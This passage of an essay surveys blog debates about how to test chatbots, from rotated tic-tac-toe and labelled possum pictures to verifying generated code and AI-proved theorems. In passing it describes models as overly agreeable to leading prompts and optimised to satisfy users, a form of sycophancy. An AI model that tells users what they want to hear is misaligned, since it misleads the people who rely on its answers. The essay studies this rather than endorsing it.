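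Another regular, David, rejected the comparison. People slip up because they are tired or distracted, he argued, and can usually see the mistake when someone points it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's games of ordinary tic-tac-toe support him, because it described its error and then repeated it. (A reader who teaches said that coaxing a right answer out of a chatbot was a lot like office hours.)

### Gelman's bluffing student

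In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, Gelman explains chatbot failures by describing a student who chooses to bluff on an exam essay rather than answer the question properly. The student writes down a stream of associations, arranged to look like past writing on the topic, and Gelman thinks a chatbot's output is much the same. The student is still intelligent, but the bluffing shows "intelligence but not reflection". Gelman therefore suggests thinking of intelligence as something you do rather than something you are. He compares it to playing soccer, where he may already be running but has to concentrate to reach top speed.

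He includes himself in this. In *Generate but verify* (2025), he admits that when someone suddenly asks his opinion in a meeting and he hasn't been paying attention, he produces something like a search of everything he has written. He says the result is often useful but won't be a creative solution to a new problem.

Unlike Smith's account, this explains how the same system can answer one question well and another with nonsense. It also suggests that concentrating should help. Gelman wondered whether the chatbot would do better on the chess puzzle if someone told it to focus and pointed out that the pieces were just being relabelled, though that hint would give away most of the answer. Agüera y Arcas had similarly written in 2022 that models like LaMDA had to say the first thing that came to mind, and that longer reasoning would require critique and revision. Reasoning models now do some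 of this, and GPT-5.2's thinking mode solved the chess puzzle, though o1 did not.

The weak part of the analogy is the bluffing. A student who bluffs knows that a proper answer exists and could have learned it, but a chatbot may be unable to give a better answer. Gelman himself wrote in February 2025 that the chatbot "has no ability to apply a common-sense or visual perspective", which is closer to Smith's view than to the student analogy.

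### How much does a wrong answer prove?

A failure shows that one model version, in one setting, did not apply an ability. It is weaker evidence that the ability is missing if models that have the ability would often fail too. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by the failure rate without the ability divided by the failure rate with it. The invented rates below illustrate how much the prompt matters when the ability is recognizing that the rotated game is the same.

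| Prompt | Failure rate with the ability | Failure rate without it | A failure shifts the odds | A success shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, like Smith's | 40% | 95% | 2.4 to 1 against the ability | 12 to 1 in favor |
| Direct yes-or-no question | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 against | 1.9 to 1 in favor |
| Leading, with the answer already in the training data | 40% | 40% | Not at all | Not at all |

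Given these numbers, failing Smith's prompt is only modest evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a capable but overly agreeable model would often fail too. Passing is strong evidence of the ability, as long as the model has not learned the answer elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained before Smith published the prompt, so its correct answer in February 2025 might be stronger evidence than several later successes. It would still be evidence only of understanding symmetry in tic-tac-toe, not of understanding in general.

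A failure in one version of a model also doesn't necessarily carry over to others. *Testing LLMs on Undergraduate Music Theory* tested models on 12 deliberately awkward questions about spelling chords. GPT-4.1 scored 16% and GPT-5.5 scored 83%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A better test

Smith came close to a better test in January 2026, which he described in the Mind Matters article *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable*. He asked Gemini 3 for a picture of a possum with five labelled body parts, and got correct labels on two consecutive days. He was still "quite certain" that no LLM knows one possum part from another, and suspected that Google had trained Gemini on his example. So he asked for six labels, then for a kangaroo, a rabbit and the six-label possum again, and all four pictures were bad. This seemed to confirm his suspicion,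 but then he tried the original prompt again and got two more bad pictures. He changed his mind, and wrote that the randomness of the answers makes LLMs hard to test.

He was right to, because eight pictures are too few to distinguish special training from luck. The original prompt had worked in two of four attempts and the variations in none of four. If the wording made no difference and the two successes fell at random among the eight attempts, both would land on the original prompt 21% of the time (6 of 28 possible arrangements).

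A better test would use unpublished puzzles, to avoid contamination. Tufino and Giovanzana (2026) raise the same issue in physics education, where the usual concept tests have been public for years. Sometimes a small change to a known puzzle is enough. Gemini 3 Pro got Smith's version of tic-tac-toe right in January 2026, but it also claimed that rotating the grid after every move would make the complexity explode. If the marks turn with the grid, every winning line is still a winning line, so the strategy stays the same, although people might lose track of the board.

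Each puzzle also needs a partner in which the change does matter. Otherwise a model could pass by always answering that nothing has changed. For the chess puzzle, the obvious partner is one in which knights and bishops swap squares but keep their moves, which makes a new game with new openings. A model should score only if it gets both puzzles right, which random guessing between "same" and "different" would achieve a quarter of the time.

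The tester should put each puzzle in a leading, a neutral and a direct form to separate agreeableness from inability. The tester should also start a new chat for every run and record the model version and settings. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 29 percentage points with three runs per prompt, as Gelman proposed in 2022, and 5 points with 100 runs. But repeating a single prompt 100 times mostly measures performance on that prompt, and the identical car wash answers show how little a repeat can add. Ten runs of each of ten puzzles would be more informative.

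Finally, people should answer the same questions, in the same words and without warning that there is a trick. I suspect quite a few would offer an opinion on whether a left or right rotation is harder. Half of the people and half of the model runs could also get an instruction to check first whether the change makes any difference. This would test Gelman's analogy directly, because telling students to concentrate can help those who are bluffing but not those who never learned the material.

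## Where did Gelman come down?

Smith ended his February 2025 tic-tac-toe test with a maxim that he has since repeated: if you know the answer, you don't need an LLM, and if you don't know it, you can't trust one. Gelman, who posted the test in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, called the maxim literally true but worried that readers would take it to mean that LLMs are useless. Bob Carpenter and others had told him that LLMs were useful in their work. He reasoned that experts often don't know the answer but can test one by running some code or looking something up.

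This weakens the maxim more than Gelman acknowledged, because if you can test an answer, it hardly matters whether you can trust its source.

Testing does take some knowledge, though. Gelman joked that LLMs understand tic-tac-toe about as well as he understands cricket, so a reader had an unnamed chatbot explain cricket in Gelman's style. The explanation was fluent and mostly right, but the chatbot wrote that bowlers legally bowl underarm. They bowl overarm, and the laws forbid underarm bowling unless both sides agree to it before the match. A cricket fan would spot the mistake immediately but wouldn't need the explanation. Gelman could look up the rule in a minute, but he would first have to suspect that the sentence was wrong.

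### Carpenter's rebuttal

Carpenter was blunter. In August 2025 he quoted the maxim on the blog and replied, "This is wrong." He thought Smith had overlooked the difference between generating a correct answer and verifying one. His example was drawing graphs in Python. He knows the tools but can never remember the exact commands for, say, putting the x-axis on a log scale and removing the labels from the y-axis. He used to look them up in documentation and tutorials. Now he describes the graph he wants, the chatbot writes the code, and he can tell whether it is right. As a result, he puts many more figures in his writing.

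Carpenter compared this to NP, a class of problems in computer science. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. Suppose you have 30 numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly 1,000. There are more than a billion possible selections, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large problem of this kind. But you can check any one selection with at most 29 additions. A good guesser would save you a lot of searching, even if some guesses were wrong.

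How much time a guesser saves depends on how long its answers take to check. If each attempt takes c minutes to prompt and check, and is right with probability p, the expected time to a correct answer is c/p, assuming that attempts are independent and the check never fails. Suppose a graph takes two minutes to request and inspect, and the code is right half the time. The expected time is four minutes, compared with 20 minutes of reading documentation. But if a paragraph takes 20 minutes to write yourself and 15 to request and check, the expected time at the same success rate is 30 minutes, so writing it yourself is faster.

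The analogy with NP also slightly overstates how easily a graph can be checked. Adding up the numbers shows whether an answer is right, but looking at a graph only shows that the axis is logarithmic, and the code could still have dropped half the data.

In *Show, don't tell*, Carpenter gave a more mathematical example, in which ChatGPT 5 marginalized a measurement-error model of Gelman's, rewriting it to average over the unknown true values instead of estimating each one. There is a good check here also, because the two versions should agree about everything else in the model. By November 2026 he was having LLMs build whole programs. In *Blokjutsu* (2026), he presented an image editor that he had designed and Claude Opus 5.5 had built, and asked readers for feedback. A whole app is much harder to check than a graph, and he was partly relying on other people to do it.

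### Good at generating, bad at verifying

Gelman thought Smith's criticisms made sense, but he also believed Carpenter. In *Generate but verify* (September 2025), he reconciled their views by concluding that "chatbots are good at generating and bad at verifying". Carpenter does well because he does the verifying himself, and Smith worries about people who skip it. Gelman guessed that skipping verification was how the US Department of Health and Human Services ended up with fake references in a report.

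One of Smith's pictures shows how a chatbot and a person might divide the work. Smith meant to ask GPT-5 for a possum with five labeled body parts, but a typing correction changed "possum" to "posse", and he got a posse with some obvious mistakes. Gelman thought the chatbot did pretty well if the goal was a picture of a posse, since a person could see the problems and fix them in Photoshop. But he expected developers to start by removing obvious errors such as misspellings. That would make the output more useful but also more misleading, because people who see a misspelled label at least know to be careful.

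Gelman connected this to his long-standing argument that fitting a statistical model and checking it are separate tasks. Fitting means finding the best values for the model's unknowns, assuming the model is right, while checking means asking whether the data look like something the model could have produced. He dislikes methods that merge the two, such as building a confidence interval from all the values that a hypothesis test does not reject.

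To see what can go wrong, suppose two instruments measure the same length, each with a standard error of 1 mm, and give readings x₁ and x₂. The test rejects a proposed length θ if (x₁ − θ)² + (x₂ − θ)² exceeds 5.99, which happens 5% of the time when θ is the true length and the instruments work as assumed.

| Difference between the readings | 95% interval around their average |
|---|---|
| 0 mm | ±1.7 mm |
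| 3.4 mm | ±0.3 mm |
| 6 mm | Empty |

The more the instruments disagree, the more precise the result appears, until no length is left. A separate check would show that at least one instrument is probably faulty.

The chatbots made a similar mistake with rotated tic-tac-toe. Smith's prompt assumed there was a new game, and o1 gave plausible advice without checking that assumption. But the comparison with statistics doesn't show that chatbots are bad at checking. A statistician can fit a model and then check it, and a chatbot might be able to do both.

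Several readers thought it could. One used LLMs to compare pairs of documents and planted inconsistencies to test them. The LLMs typically found all of these, along with a few others that several rounds of human review had missed. They also raised some false alarms, but these took little time to dismiss. Another reader had an LLM write tests for a program that worked out the best times of day for a company to take certain actions. The tests exposed bugs in code that the reader had written and had been using for months. When Dale worked out the net present value of two income streams with DeepSeek in early 2025, DeepSeek began with the wrong formula. After Dale corrected it, along with a misplaced parenthesis of his own, DeepSeek checked the new answer unprompted by calculating the value year by year, which Dale rarely saw students do.

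Calling chatbots "bad at verifying" is too strong. It is more defensible to say that they often don't check their answers unless asked, and that nobody should rely on them as the only check.

Other readers doubted that people are good at verifying. One found checking reasonable-sounding text much more work than writing it, and said that finding a subtle bug is usually harder than writing code. This is the best objection to Carpenter, because it applies to much of what people use chatbots for. Another reader's experience with database queries was closer to Carpenter's. Claude's queries were usually wrong, but they were laid out so clearly that the errors were easy to spot. The reader's own queries took half an hour to type and were ugly. Whether an LLM saves time seems to depend more on how easily people can spot its mistakes than on how often it makes them.

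Checking was also patchy before chatbots. In November 2026 Gelman looked up the six citations of his joke article about surveying zombies, and described the results in *Zombie citations*. Five were basically right. The sixth cited the article for the probability that a single vote decides an election, which is in a different paper of his. He estimated the rate of bad citations at one in six and noted that this one came from the pre-AI era. Six citations are too few to estimate the rate precisely (a 95% interval runs from under 1% to 64%), but people now blame chatbots for the same kind of mistake.

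Jessica, who also writes for the blog, pointed out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) that anyone can now ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reproduce a paper's analysis and then vary the choices its authors made. By November she was running all her papers through an AI checker before sending them out. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, she wrote that the best models find errors that co-workers miss but can also miss major ones unless someone tells them what to look for. She objected to reviewers pasting in AI criticisms that they can't assess themselves, and thought AI was more likely to help when the criticisms fell within the reviewer's expertise, which is very close to Gelman's point about experts.

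### Retroactively validated hype

Gelman's distinction between generating and verifying is about what chatbots can do at a given moment. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (January 2026), he tried to explain why the debate about them keeps shifting. In year T, a company claims its AI can do something that it can't. Smith or someone else publishes an embarrassing example. The many smart people working on the program try to fix the general weakness as well as that particular answer. By year T+1 the AI can do the thing, "or something like it", and the hype has roughly come true.

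Smith's examples fit this pattern quite well. Within three months of his first test, GPT-3 gave sensible advice about walking downstairs backwards, and GPT-5.2 recognized the trick in the chess puzzle that o1 had gotten wrong.

Readers disagreed about what kind of fixes developers make. One asked whether anything had brought LLMs closer to understanding, rather than making them better at guessing what will satisfy a user. Another objected to Gelman's talk of patches, arguing that nobody can edit billions of parameters to correct one answer. A third replied that developers can fine-tune the model further or add hidden instructions to the conversation. This reader accepted the word "patches" but compared them to pressing a bumpy sheet of metal flat, because a change in one place always has effects elsewhere, which may be good or bad.

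Gelman thinks AI hype is different from hype about Theranos or the hyperloop because AI often seems to end up delivering some version of what was promised. Theranos was a blood-testing company, and the hyperloop was a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed. He also contrasts AI hype with published claims such as one that subliminal smiley faces shift attitudes on immigration by 18 percentage points. Some mixture of unrealistic assumptions, bad statistics, uncritical promotion and sometimes lying kept these things going, though they never worked as advertised.

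This is a fair description of the past few years, but it's easier to apply in hindsight. People who believed in Theranos also expected the technology to catch up with the claims. The best reason to expect this of AI is that it has happened repeatedly, which is evidence about AI claims in general but only weak evidence about any particular one. "Something like it" is also a generous standard. And a claim that comes true in year T+1 doesn't help someone who relied on it for a medical decision in year T.

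Not everyone agreed that AI was steadily improving. One reader quoted an IEEE Spectrum article whose author had found that coding assistants were getting worse. Jobs that would have taken ten hours without AI had taken five with it, but now often took seven or eight. That looks like a temporary setback at most, given what Carpenter was building with Claude by the end of the year. Another reader predicted, in Gelman's terms, that in year T+1 most models would still be poor at challenging a user's question unless asked to. The car wash failures later in 2026 suggest that this was a good prediction.

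Carpenter asked whether Gelman was accusing him of hype, since the post mentioned Carpenter's admiration for GPT-4 just before the passage on AI hype. Gelman said he had meant Carpenter as an example of someone describing real progress, in contrast to the hype that Smith criticized.

Dale objected that a stream of amusing failures would probably scare off the wrong people. Those who take the warnings seriously may be the ones most likely to notice an AI's mistakes, while those who ignore the warnings keep using AI without being able to tell what is false. Gelman replied that he wasn't dismissing AI, only misplaced trust in it. That clarifies his position but doesn't answer Dale's question of whether the examples reach the people who trust AI too much.

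### Proofs that a computer can check

In *Generate but verify*, Gelman compared chatbot output to his own unthinking replies in meetings. He said those replies would never be "a creative solution to a new problem". Mathematics is a good test of this claim, because an open problem is new by definition and a correct proof is hard to dismiss as bluffing.

In January 2026 a reader asked Gelman whether he had followed recent AI work on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was keeping a public list of AI contributions to them. Bigger results followed. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step.

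Gelman's remark is out of date as a description of what AI systems can do, but it's still a reasonable warning about a quick answer from a chatbot. He could say that it still holds because he was talking about answers produced without reflection, while these systems reason at length and test their ideas. But that defense would make the remark impossible to disprove, because any creative solution would count as evidence of reflection.

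The proofs strongly support Carpenter's argument and are an even clearer counterexample to Smith's maxim. Nobody knew the answer, so there was good reason to ask the model, and people don't have to trust it because Lean checks the proof. They still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

Gelman's view has held up fairly well too. In September 2025 he wrote that the goal was presumably for computers to do the verification as well, but that "we're not there yet". In mathematics they now can, although an ordinary program with fixed rules, such as Lean, does the final check, not an LLM. The reader who brought up the Erdős problems saw the limits of this. The same models would also state blatant falsehoods about simple text or numbers, and most everyday problems have nothing like Lean to catch them.

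### What changed and what didn't

Gelman has been both impressed and irritated from the start. In January 2022 he called AI programs amazing while laughing at GPT-3's answers. In February 2025, when a reader dismissed LLMs as glorified parlor tricks, he replied that this was like calling a 747 a "glorified children's toy". In August 2025 he said again that he was frustrated with people's unrealistic expectations, not with the chatbots. He compared chatbots to Google, which is useful as long as people don't assume that everything it finds is accurate.

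His idea of what chatbots are good for has changed more. In 2022 he suggested they were for chatting, but by 2025 he saw them as serious tools for people who can check the results. He has also become more willing to believe that the improvements are real. In March 2022 he repeated Smith's mistaken accusation that people were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand, but by 2026 he credited developers with programming "something more general". The blog's *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025) predicted that language models would keep succeeding even without any systematic research.

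Gelman is still not keen to read what chatbots write. In *To the three different people who sent me chatbot emails today*, Gelman (2026) told the senders, "Just send me your goddamn prompt." He would have learned from the prompt what they wanted to say, without having to work out which parts of the email they actually meant.
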